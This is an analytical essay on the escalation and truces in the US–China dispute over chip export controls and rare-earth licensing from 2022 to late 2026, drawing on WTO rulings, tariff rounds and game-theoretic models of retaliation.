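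China was responding to the United States, but there is little sign that the United States was responding to China's retaliation, so this exchange wasn't a retaliation spiral. In October 2023 the bureau said its rules were needed to close loopholes, and in December 2024 American officials cited new ways around the controls and China's progress towards making its own chips. None of the bureau's announcements mentioned gallium or Micron.

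The United States kept tightening its controls mainly because Chinese companies and their suppliers found ways around them. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, which alarmed officials in Washington far more than China's mineral licences had. If this reading is correct, milder Chinese retaliation wouldn't have stopped the tightening. Only a first rule that couldn't be evaded, or a US government willing to tolerate evasion, could have done that.

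### Why the WTO could not contain the exchange

China had reason to expect little from DS615. Three days before it filed, a WTO panel had ruled for China and three other countries against Trump's 2018 metal tariffs, and the United States had promptly said it would keep them. Kanth (2022) reported both events in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*, although the chip controls came from export regulations, not from the CHIPS Act, which is a subsidy law. He expected the new case to last three or four years.

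The American defence rested on the security exception in Article XXI of the main trade treaty. It covers any action that a state "considers necessary" for its security, if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms and other military supplies, or is taken in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". The United States reads "considers necessary" as meaning that each state judges its own case. The American ambassador to the WTO, Pagán (2023), restated this when she agreed to let Taiwan join the consultations, writing that security issues are "not susceptible to review" by WTO judges.

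Four panels have disagreed.

| Ruling | Measure | Panel's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory | There was an emergency, and Russia's measures were lawful |
| June 2020 | Saudi Arabia's treatment of a Qatari broadcaster | The exception covered denying it Saudi lawyers, but not failing to prosecute the pirates who copied its programmes |
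| December 2022 | American tariffs on steel and aluminium | There was no emergency, so the tariffs were unlawful |
| December 2022 | American rule that goods from Hong Kong carry a "China" label | Relations were not bad enough to count as an emergency, so the rule was unlawful |

These panels gave each state considerable freedom to decide what its security required, but insisted on judging for themselves whether an emergency existed. Under the Hong Kong ruling's standard, the United States might have had trouble showing that its relations with China in October 2022 amounted to an emergency. It would have had a better argument under the provision on military supplies, which requires no emergency. That may be one reason the bureau stressed weapons, though the emphasis also fits what officials believed. A panel hearing the military supplies argument would have had to decide whether a chip bound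 for a Chinese internet company indirectly supplies an army because the company's work might later help the army.

The outcome would hardly have mattered, because the losing government could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has lacked the judges to hear cases since 2019. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) counted 25 disputes stuck there at the end of 2022. James Bacchus, an American former member of that body, wrote that its absence would let the United States escape what would probably have been billions of dollars in annual trade sanctions over the metal tariffs. The United States appealed the metals ruling, which left the ruling without effect. No panel had ruled on the chip controls by the end of 2024.

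Unlike Europe in the steel case, China had no WTO date or ceiling for its retaliation, so it chose its own timing and targets. It also came to rely on the same security exception as the United States. In December 2022 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in China Daily, said the exception was "not a safe haven for unilateralism and protectionism". Seven months later, China gave national security as its reason for requiring licences to export gallium. If a WTO panel had read the exception strictly, its ruling might have threatened China's mineral controls as well as the American chip rules.

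### Why China did not believe the controls were narrow

The Biden administration called its approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a small number of technologies. CNAS's *China Goes on the Offensive in the Chip War* (2023) similarly described the original plan as denying China a limited group of advanced chips. If Chinese leaders had believed the controls would stay limited, they could have put up with them.

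China's commerce ministry rejected the claim. In its WTO complaint it accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, and after the December 2024 rules it said the United States "talks one way and acts another" (Global Times, *US talks one way and acts another*, 2024). Ministries say such things about most sanctions, and it is hard to know what this one really believed, but there was some good evidence for its accusations.

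Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the processing scores of the most powerful Nvidia chip of 2025 and the most powerful one that each version of the rules would have allowed China to buy. The 2025 chip scored 3.5 times as high as the one allowed under the 2022 rules and 23.6 times as high as the one allowed under the January 2025 rules. The comparison leaves out memory, which also matters for AI, but it shows how much the limits tightened after American officials had described them as targeted.

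The ban on selling the A800 and H800 to China probably did the most damage to American credibility, because Nvidia had built both chips to comply with limits published a year earlier. ITIF objects that companies that follow the rules shouldn't lose sales when the rules change. Chinese buyers could conclude that they couldn't depend on a product just because it was legal.

American officials could reply that they always wanted to deny China a certain level of computing power, and that they corrected the first rule because it failed to do so. I think this is mostly true of October 2023 but less so of December 2024. In 2022 the bureau's stated concern was high-end chips with military uses. By 2024 its two stated objectives were to slow Chinese work on advanced AI that could change warfare and to impair China's development of its own chip industry. Neither objective, nor anything else in the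 bureau's three announcements, mentions using the American lead to buy time for AI safety work, the benefit Aschenbrenner hoped for.

To make its claim that the controls were narrow credible, Washington would have had to commit to fixed limits, for example by promising not to change them for three years, and then let Nvidia sell chips that fell just under them. The administration chose to keep the controls effective instead, and it is hard to see how it could have done both while companies kept designing products around the rules.

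Unlike the chip limits, one part of the October 2022 package made clear to Beijing exactly what would trigger a penalty and what would lift it. American inspectors sometimes visit foreign buyers to check who is using a product, and Chinese officials had been delaying these visits. The bureau announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, it would put the buyer on a warning list, and after 60 more days it could move the buyer to the Entity List. China began allowing more checks, and by August 2023 the bureau had removed dozens of Chinese companies from the warning list.

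### The information exchange of 2023

In August 2023 the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, visited Beijing and agreed with her counterpart, Wang Wentao, that officials from their ministries would exchange information on enforcing export controls and explain their rules to each other. Raimondo said that the United States would not use the exchange to negotiate over national security. During her visit Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip, and CSIS quotes Chinese state media boasting that "extreme suppression by the US has failed".

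Seven weeks after the agreement, the United States issued the October 2023 rules. Reuters had reported at the start of that month that American officials had warned Beijing to expect them, hoping to keep relations stable. Early warning makes a government less likely to mistake a new rule for a sudden change of policy. No public evidence suggests that either ministry eased a control because of the exchange, and the exchange didn't prevent the measures of December 2024.

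Its design limited what it could achieve. In the tit-for-tat games, better information helps when one player has misread a friendly move as hostile. Chinese officials could learn what the chip rules said without a meeting. They doubted that the rules would stay the same, and the American officials at the meeting had no authority to promise that they would.

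## The escalation of 2025 and the Busan truce

In 2025, after the United States and China had twice come close to cutting off trade that both needed, American officials began to bargain over export controls, which the Biden administration had treated as settled policy. From 2022 to 2024, China had responded to American controls, but the United States had paid little attention to those responses. In 2025 each government reacted to the other's responses, which makes that year the closest the chip dispute has come to a retaliation spiral.

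### Tariffs, rare earths and the H20

President Trump returned to office in January 2025. By March he had put an extra 20% tariff on Chinese goods, citing China's role in supplying the ingredients of fentanyl, and China had answered with tariffs on American farm products. On 2 April he announced new tariffs on almost every country, including 34% on China. Baldwin (2026) recounts in *When Trump Met Escalation Dominance* that China matched the 34%, Trump raised the US rate to 84% and then 125%, and China matched both increases, all within nine days of the announcement.

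Both governments escalated deliberately. According to American Affairs, a policy journal, Trump thought that a large trade deficit gave Washington "escalation dominance" because the other country had more exports to lose. China had indeed run short of American goods to tax in 2018. In 2025 it matched the American tariff rates, and on 4 April its commerce ministry also began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. CSIS's *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* describes this as retaliation for the tariffs, although the licences applied to buyers in every country. The International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* estimates that China made 94% of the world's permanent magnets in 2024.

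In the same month, the administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 limits. The chip calculates slowly but has fast memory, which makes it useful for running models. The government cited the risk that Chinese buyers would put H20s into a supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. This was the second time the United States had restricted chips built to comply with its own rules, after the A800 and H800.

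### Two readings of the Geneva agreement

American importers stopped ordering once tariffs passed 100%. Retailers warned of empty shelves, and on 22 April the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the situation "unsustainable", according to the Claremont Review of Books. On 9 May, before talks began, Trump suggested cutting the rate to about 80%. Three days later, in Geneva, both governments cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days. This left US tariffs on Chinese goods at 30%, including the fentanyl tariffs, and Chinese tariffs on American goods at 10%.

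The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) announced that China would "eliminate retaliation", which American officials took to include the rare-earth licences. China had promised only to drop non-tariff measures aimed at the United States, and it held that the licences were a security policy that applied to everyone. In 2023 such official reasons had given China a way to back down without losing face, but this time they gave it a reason to concede nothing. Baldwin wonders whether the American team was inexperienced or rushed. The Chinese negotiators may also have noticed the misunderstanding and kept quiet about it.

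The day after Geneva, the US Commerce Department warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's AI chips could break American export rules. Kelly and Hirson, in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*, say that Beijing responded by tightening its rare-earth licences. CSIS's *London Calling* puts more weight on American frustration that China had never loosened them. Each government could therefore believe that it was only responding to the other, as in the tit-for-tat game with one misread move. Press accounts suggested that the Huawei guidance had also surprised the American negotiators, though nobody has verified this.

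The United States then escalated. In late May it restricted sales of chip design software, jet engines and ethane to China, and said it would revoke the visas of Chinese students. Trump wrote that China "has totally violated its agreement with us" (Trivium China, 2025).

### Factories without magnets

Most of the many small motors in a modern car's wipers, seats and steering use rare-earth magnets. China's magnet exports in April were 45% lower than a year earlier. In May they fell to 1.2 million kilograms, the least since early 2020, according to Euronews (2025). *China's rare earths are flowing again, but not freely* reported that exports had fallen roughly 75% since the restrictions began, and that some car production lines in Asia, Europe and the United States had halted.

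On 4 June CLEPA (2025), the association of European car suppliers, said that several production lines and plants had closed. Companies had submitted hundreds of licence applications, and the Chinese authorities had approved about a quarter of them. Some applicants said they had been asked for confidential technical information.

The best-known American case is Ford's Explorer factory in Chicago, which stood idle for a week in May. "It's day to day," Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025). "We have had to shut down factories." Ford Authority (2025), a news site about the company, adds that Ford had already planned to close the factory for a week in the coming months and brought the closure forward. Volkswagen said its supplies were stable. The industry as a whole therefore lost fairly little production, and governments were probably more concerned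 about much larger losses once stocks ran out.

Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 5 June at Trump's request, and their negotiators met in London the following week. By 26 June both governments had confirmed a deal under which China would process rare-earth licences faster, and the United States would lift its new restrictions and keep admitting Chinese students. Neither country published the full text. The share of licence requests granted reached 50–60%, according to CLEPA's *Progress in export license processing*, which still warned of disruption over the summer.

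CSIS considered the American controls of May and June new because they seemed designed to be temporary. The Biden administration had told China that it would have to live with American controls. An export control imposed in order to be lifted more closely resembles the 2018 tariffs on China, and so is more likely to lead to escalation.

### The H20 comes back

In July Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences to sell the H20. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told reporters that the licences were part of the deal over magnets. In August the administration agreed to take 15% of the revenue from the sales.

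The administration also had a commercial reason for approving H20 sales. According to Rhodium Group, a research firm, it hoped to deny Huawei an open market. The firm contrasts two kinds of chip control. A "freeze-in-place" policy, like that of 2022, sets a fixed performance limit. A "sliding scale" raises the limit as Chinese chips improve, so that American companies can always offer something slightly better. A sliding scale should provoke Chinese leaders less, but it also does less to preserve an American lead. China received the approval coolly, and its internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security flaws in the H20.

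Froman (2025), in *Celebrating the Arsonist*, thought the decision blurred the distinction between security and commerce. American governments had kept export controls out of trade talks to reserve them for the most important technologies. If Washington is willing to trade a control away, Beijing has a reason to find out what Washington would accept in exchange.

The summer was otherwise calm. Talks in Stockholm extended the tariff suspension for another 90 days, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Continues the Suspension of the Heightened Tariffs* (2025) called the negotiations "productive". In mid-September the two sides reached an outline deal in Madrid on the American business of the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. Bessent said that China had not got any existing measures removed, only "the promise of things that won't happen". Trump and Xi spoke by telephone on 19 September.

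### The affiliates rule

Ten days after that call, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule extending its Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms, counting their stakes together. Until then, the restrictions had generally not reached companies that a listed firm owned, so the firm could buy through a subsidiary. The technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, in *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact*, gives the example of a firm owned 35% by one listed company and 15% by another, which the rule covers.

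Geopolitechs cites an estimate by the risk consultancy Kharon that the rule would raise the number of restricted entities from about 3,400 to tens of thousands. The Bureau of Industry and Security seems to have expected little paperwork. Its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) calculated that pausing the rule for a year would save 245 licence applications. The two figures measure different things, since many exporters would stop selling to a doubtful customer rather than apply for a licence. But an agency that judges a rule by licence applications could easily underestimate how severe it would look to Beijing.

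The rule closed an obvious loophole, and officials who had worked on it for months may have seen no connection with the trade talks. The newsletter Geopolitechs asked whether American agencies were working at cross-purposes, since the White House had reportedly told the Commerce Department to hold back new measures while talks continued. *Beijing calls for talks with Washington*, in the newsletter Pekingnology, quotes Chairman Rabbit, a well-connected Chinese blogger. He thought it much more plausible that officials had pushed the rule through from below while Trump paid little attention than that Trump's circle had planned it to gain leverage before a summit, though he admitted that his evidence was indirect.

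Chinese officials seem to have reached the same conclusion. The New York Times' *China Got Trump's Attention but Renewed a Risky Game of Chicken* (2025) reported that the rule surprised Beijing, which blamed hawks in the administration. If so, the rule was the kind of error that Wu and Axelrod's contrite strategy repairs. But Washington showed no contrition and later traded the rule's suspension for a Chinese concession.

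### The controls of 9 October

About an hour after the affiliates rule appeared, China's commerce ministry said it would take "necessary measures". On 9 October it published six announcements. *Hall of Mirrors*, from the Belgian think tank the Egmont Institute, lists the main parts. China added five rare earths to the seven that already needed licences, and restricted the technology for mining, refining and recycling them. From December, foreign companies would also need a Chinese licence to export certain products made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, or $50 of a $50,000 machine.

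The Chinese rules copied the design of American export controls. Egmont notes that they had their own 50% ownership test and singled out advanced logic and memory chips, much as the American controls of 2022 did. The Chinese ministry complained that the United States restricted over 3,000 items and China only about 900, and that some American rules applied to foreign goods with any American content. China had protested such rules at the WTO in 2022.

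The potential damage was far larger than in April. The IEA estimated that graphite controls announced at the same time could put about $300 billion of production outside China at risk if China fully enforced them, Hiru News reported.

Trump said the announcement had blindsided him. On 10 October he threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, along with export controls on critical software. Both countries began charging port fees on each other's ships on 14 October. Another New York Times report, excerpted by Political Wire (2025), found that each side seemed convinced the other had overplayed its hand.

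China escalated deliberately, but observers disagree about why. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told The New York Times that Beijing wanted to remind Trump to take charge of China policy himself. Pekingnology quotes a Wall Street Journal report that China meant to force concessions on tariffs and technology controls, and that its chief negotiator had asked in Madrid for the removal of both. That would fit the deterrence model, in which earlier concessions, such as allowing H20 sales, invite larger demands. Pekingnology questions the report because the ministry's long statement of 12 October contained no such demands and asked for talks. China's controls must have taken months to draft, so the affiliates rule can't have been their only cause, though it probably determined when China used them.

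Beijing seems to have misjudged the reaction, and Yun Sun of the Stimson Center thought so too. Fortune (2025) reported that officials in Europe and Japan condemned the controls and that the G7, a group of rich democracies, promised a united response. The ministry stressed that licences were not bans and that civilian buyers need not worry, apparently to limit the damage.

Other countries suffered too. The affiliates rule threatened Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese owner was on the Entity List. The Dutch government took control of the company the day after the rule came out, and China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which supplied simple chips to carmakers. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Watching China in Europe* (2025), the American rule was one trigger of the crisis.

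### What the truce suspended

Negotiators agreed on an outline in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and Trump and Xi confirmed it in Busan on October 30. Each government published its own account, and the table combines the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) with the statement from China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM. The exact dates of the Chinese measures come from the law firms Pillsbury and Morrison Foerster, in *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*.

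| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls of autumn 2025 | Suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 | Suspended the six announcements of 9 October from 7 November 2025 to 10 November 2026 |
| Mineral ban of December 2024 | No matching step | Suspended the ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and the stricter graphite checks, until 27 November 2026 |
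| Tariffs | Cut the fentanyl tariff from 20% to 10%, and kept 24 points of the April tariff suspended until 10 November 2026 | Agreed to adjust its own retaliatory tariffs in return |
| Port fees | Suspended for one year | Suspended for one year |
| Blacklisted American companies | – | Ended one set of measures from March 2025 and suspended another from April for a year |
| Soybeans | – | According to the White House, promised to buy 12 million tonnes by the end of 2025 and 25 million a year from 2026 to 2028 |

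The White House also said China would end its investigations of American chip companies and act against fentanyl ingredients. Trump called off the 100% tariff.

The American and Chinese accounts differ on the most valuable item. The American account says China will issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which it calls the "de facto removal" of all China's controls since 2023. The Chinese account doesn't mention general licences and says only that China will "study and refine specific plans". A similar difference had undone the Geneva agreement within weeks. This time neither side escalated over the difference, although Baldwin notes that American manufacturers were still complaining about supplies in January 2026.

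Several controls stayed in force. China still required licences for the seven rare earths it had restricted in April 2025. It suspended only the article on minerals in its December 2024 order, so its ban on sales of dual-use goods to the American military continued. The United States kept its controls on advanced chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines. Neither account mentions AI safety. Froman adds that the leaders had dropped older American complaints about Chinese subsidies and overproduction, which he thinks will cause the next conflict.

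### Why they suspended the rules and did not repeal them

The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the affiliates rule with an order that would bring it back into force on 10 November 2026 unless the bureau acted again. If the bureau had repealed the rule, it would have had to issue a new one to restore it, and Beijing could have treated that as a fresh attack. The governments later moved the truce's deadline to 10 January 2027. Bessent described the suspension as a straight exchange for China's, according to Kharon.

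China had the same interest in keeping its threat. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Between Tactical Easing and Strategic Confrontation* calls the Chinese delay "a strategic withholding of leverage". It also points to domestic politics, since Trump wanted calm markets before the 2026 elections and Xi wanted stability for economic reform. Kelly and Hirson add that Beijing had little reason to make Trump a permanent concession because it couldn't know what policy would follow his presidency.

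There is a good case for such deals between governments that don't trust each other, because they work like the small steps Jervis recommended. If China had broken its promise on rare earths in March 2026, the United States could have restored the affiliates rule without having given up anything lasting.

The main drawback is that the restrictions return if nobody acts. A quarrel, an election or distraction near the deadline could restart the conflict even if neither leader wanted it. Deadlines also encourage governments to adopt measures they can trade away later. Baldwin compares the weeks before Busan to a pump-and-dump share fraud, because both sides announced new measures shortly before the summit and withdrew most of them at it. The comparison implies that the October crisis was partly staged, but it doesn't explain the surprise in both capitals. A suspended rule also still worries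 the companies it might affect. A Chinese firm with a listed shareholder, for example, had good reason to spend the year looking for suppliers outside the United States.

### Why the escalation stopped

Kelly and Hirson think both governments stopped escalating because each had learned how much harm the other could do. They describe the result as an equilibrium that rests on "mutually assured supply chain disruption". China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based website, uses a similar phrase that also alludes to nuclear deterrence. Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, whom Hvylya quotes, calls the truce a "gentleman's handshake" that holds because both leaders accept the constraints of interdependence.

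Baldwin thinks Washington lost. Trump offered lower tariffs before the Geneva talks had started, and from then on American tariffs on China only fell, while China kept its licensing system. China could withhold magnets with little harm to itself, and many manufacturers have no substitute for them. The United States had no equally effective measure, since Chinese companies had been finding ways around the chip controls for years. A European diplomat told the German Marshall Fund that the United States would now "think twice" before imposing new security measures on China.

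The events of spring 2025 fit Baldwin's account fairly well, though he attributes much of the damage to the American tariffs themselves. A government whose tariffs raise the price of parts for its own factories can be forced to back down even without rare-earth controls. Both sides made concessions in June, which suggests that the American restrictions on ethane, engines and software had hurt China too.

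The October outcome fits mutual vulnerability better than China simply having the upper hand. China got a year's pause on the affiliates rule and port fees, and a ten-point tariff cut, but not the removal of the tariffs and chip controls that it had reportedly asked for in Madrid. It also suspended its December 2024 mineral ban, even though the American chip controls that had provoked the ban stayed in force. China had reasons to settle. The New York Times noted that exports were among the few things still driving its economy, and China's new controls were pushing Europe and Japan towards Washington.

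Still, China's leverage changed what the United States was willing to discuss. In 2023 Raimondo had refused to negotiate over security controls, but by October 2025 the United States was bargaining with an export control. In December Trump went further and said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in return for a quarter of the revenue. He had other motives, including Nvidia's lobbying and the theory that American sales would hold back Huawei. China's leverage therefore doesn't fully explain the loosening, but it made new controls look riskier.

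The threat that keeps the two governments from escalating also discourages Washington from closing loopholes in its chip controls. That is a problem for anyone who wants the controls to protect a lead, because leaky controls had the worst result in the race model. People who worry more about enmity can still see the truce as an improvement, since it makes both sides think before acting, even if neither trusts the other more.

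Mutual vulnerability may also not last, because each government is using the truce to escape it. Bessent promised to reduce American dependence on Chinese rare earths within 18 to 24 months, but Baldwin quotes an industry executive who thought a full supply chain outside China would take 10 to 15 years. The Pentagon invested $400 million in MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine. Hiru News, citing the IEA, reported that governments' financing commitments for new critical mineral projects had more than quadrupled in two years, to $65 billion in 2025. China's new five-year plan aims at self-sufficiency in chips and software. Kelly and Hirson warn that the balance will weaken if either side ends its dependence well before the other. That side could then impose controls with less fear of retaliation, and the side still dependent would have reason to act before its own leverage ran out.

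## New American controls under the truce in 2026

The truce suspended specific measures, but its published terms did not bar either government from adding others. Both did so in 2026, and the truce held. The largest addition came on 16 November, when the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of advanced AI chips abroad. China threatened countermeasures, but a week later it extended its pause on the mineral ban.

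| When | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Allows case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 chip | – |
| June | Has labelled leading Chinese technology companies as military-linked | Cuts ten American companies off from dual-use goods |
| 31 July to 5 August | Adds more than 40 Chinese organisations to a forced-labour blacklist | Restricts exports of drone parts, among other measures |
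| September to early November | Agrees to extend the truce to 10 January 2027 | Extends its suspended measures to match |
| 16 to 24 November | Restricts remote access to advanced chips | Protests, then extends its pause on the mineral ban |

### A conditional licence for the H200

Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China, and the rule allowing it took effect on 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed it would refuse a licence for such a chip. It now judges each application for buyers inside China on its merits, as long as the chip scores under 21,000 for processing power and has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The strictest controls had previously begun at a processing power score of 4,800.

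Most of the conditions put American customers first. The exporter has to certify that sales to China won't delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American buyers need. For each type of chip, it can ship China at most half the number it has shipped to customers in the United States, so if those customers have received 600,000 H200s, it can ship up to 300,000 to China. An independent American laboratory has to test samples before the chips leave. The Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

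The cap is based only on sales of the same chip, so it will stop rising once American customers move on to newer ones. China would then have to wait for the bureau to approve a better model. This resembles the "sliding scale" that Rhodium Group described.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, loosening a control makes the leader more careful only if it reduces enmity enough to outweigh the effect of a smaller lead. The January rule probably did little to reassure Beijing. Washington could change the rules again, as it had in April 2025 when it began requiring licences for the H20, and part of the stated case for selling to China was that American chips would hold back Huawei.

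Under the rule, the bureau still presumed that it would refuse chips for a Chinese company's data centre outside China. Such a company could apply for H200s for a site in Shanghai but would normally be refused them for its own site in Malaysia. A Malaysian company, however, could buy better chips and rent them to the Chinese company.

### Lists answered with lists

Trump visited Xi in Beijing in mid-May, and the two leaders reaffirmed the truce, but lower-level disputes continued. On 4 June, China's commerce ministry protested against an American move to close "regulatory loopholes" in the chip industry, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). The ministry asked Washington to change course but announced no penalty.

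China went further on 22 June, after the Pentagon designated leading Chinese technology companies as linked to the military. Seth (2026) reports in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* that China barred exporters from supplying dual-use goods to ten American companies and shut 46 out of government procurement. The export ban also covers anyone in another country who passes on dual-use goods from China to the ten companies.

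Washington hopes that two of the ten companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, will reduce its dependence on Chinese minerals. If they need Chinese equipment or materials, the listing could slow that effort and prolong China's leverage. Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Seth that the restrictions "underscore how fragile the bilateral truce is".

On 31 July, one day after the two countries' trade negotiators spoke by video, the Department of Homeland Security added more than 40 Chinese organisations to its forced-labour blacklist. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, had meanwhile restricted Chinese routers, drones, testing laboratories and undersea cables. By 5 August China had responded with tighter controls on drone parts, a security investigation into imported printers and copiers, and penalties for six American organisations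 and for American testing companies. In Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026), a ministry spokesperson promised further countermeasures if Washington added new restrictions.

The July listing resembles the affiliates rule of September 2025, which appeared ten days after a call between the presidents. Both times, Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether the Americans they were talking to controlled the officials writing the rules.

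China's replies in June and August look more like tit-for-tat than a retaliation spiral. China mostly answered blacklists with blacklists, and said under what condition it would do more. It also left the mineral ban and the broad controls of October 2025 suspended, although restoring either would have hurt American industry much more. Both governments fought over individual companies while protecting the main bargain.

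### Two more months

The truce was due to expire on 10 November. On 23 September, as Xi was arriving in Washington for a state visit, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the governments would extend it to 10 January. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), he and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed whether one broad agreement could replace piecemeal ones. Bessent said China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year but was falling short on other farm goods.

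The governments also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and reached a deal on American coal, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed at the same summit to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). China formally extended its side of the truce on 9 November, a day before the old deadline (AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026)).

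A two-month extension limits how much either side can lose if the other cheats, much as Jervis's small steps do. It also makes the governments renegotiate constantly. A carmaker can't plan its magnet supplies around a date eight weeks away. The short deadline also gives each government a reason to find something new to trade before the next round of talks.

### What the November rule changed

Since October 2023 the licence requirement had also covered chips that Chinese companies bought abroad, but they could still rent the same chips from foreign data centres. Rented chips had become an important source of computing power for Chinese AI developers.

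The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the new rule a "logical extension of existing controls". The bureau released it as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, though the bureau can revise it after reading public comments. It came into force on 19 November.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the centre will supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined processing score of 12 million. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 would reach it. Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so no Chinese laboratory could train one at a single site below the threshold.

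Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which stops an operator from splitting a large cluster into small ones on paper. A data centre that later takes on Chinese customers also needs a licence, even if it bought its chips for another purpose. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from many unconnected operators. That would probably be enough to run models but not to train a very large one, because chips used for training have to exchange results constantly.

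The second main change concerns five countries that the bureau considers likely places for chips to leak to China: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer there whose ultimate parent company is not American. A Malaysian cloud company has to wait for Washington's approval, while an American competitor building in Malaysia needs only to be covered by the exporter's reports. The bureau also threatened import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

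The third change makes it harder for Chinese companies to have advanced chips made abroad. When a chip designer without American approval orders an advanced chip, the factory must presume it is a restricted data-centre chip. The rule gives designers from certain countries fewer ways to prove otherwise.

How much the new controls hurt Chinese developers depends on enforcement. The bureau will review data-centre licence applications case by case rather than presume refusal. The rule exempts recommendation systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. Chinese companies can also still rent chips in data centres inside the United States, according to *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026). Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

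The bureau said it was concerned that China could use this computing power for weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The rule also uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", the term in earlier rules, because an executive order required agencies to make the change. According to the White House, Xi agreed to the new term in September. Even so, its appearance on almost every page could reinforce the suspicions of any Chinese reader who thinks Washington is racing for superintelligence.

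### Who wrote it

Shortly before the rule appeared, Trump's Republican Party lost the midterm elections. On 12 November Jensen Huang, the most influential advocate of selling chips to China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid reports of a relationship with a woman suspected of spying for China. The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) reported that critics of China in Congress used the scandal to push three bills that would restrict technology exports further. A rule of this length takes more than four days to write, so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its content.

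The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credited the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council in the accompanying press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

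The Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, may not have fully supported the rule. IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump's China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had pushed for a softer approach, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and much of the National Security Council staff supported broader limits.

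Some supporters of a tougher policy worried that Trump would trade the rule away in his talks with Xi. That suggests they hadn't designed it to be bargained away, unlike the American controls of May and June 2025. It looks more like the Biden administration's controls, which closed loopholes regardless of what China did. But Trump decides what happens to the rule, and he has bargained with export controls before.

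### Why Beijing protested and then waited

China's commerce ministry responded on 17 November by accusing the United States of stretching the idea of national security and departing from the consensus between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

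The consensus behind the truce is largely unwritten. According to Stan, Washington was to hold off on new technology controls while China kept critical minerals flowing. American officials, for their part, complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly. The think tank CSIS calculated that American imports of the restricted rare-earth compounds and metals from China averaged 19.3 tonnes a month between November 2025 and September 2026, according to IANS, compared with 76.8 tonnes before the licences of April 2025.

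Each government can therefore argue that the other broke the bargain first. Some of the fall in imports may be due to American buyers finding other suppliers or using up stocks, but Washington cannot easily distinguish that from deliberate delay. A similar disagreement about unwritten terms wrecked the Geneva agreement within weeks.

This time China could easily have retaliated by letting its pause of the ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November it extended the pause to 27 January 2027 (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)).

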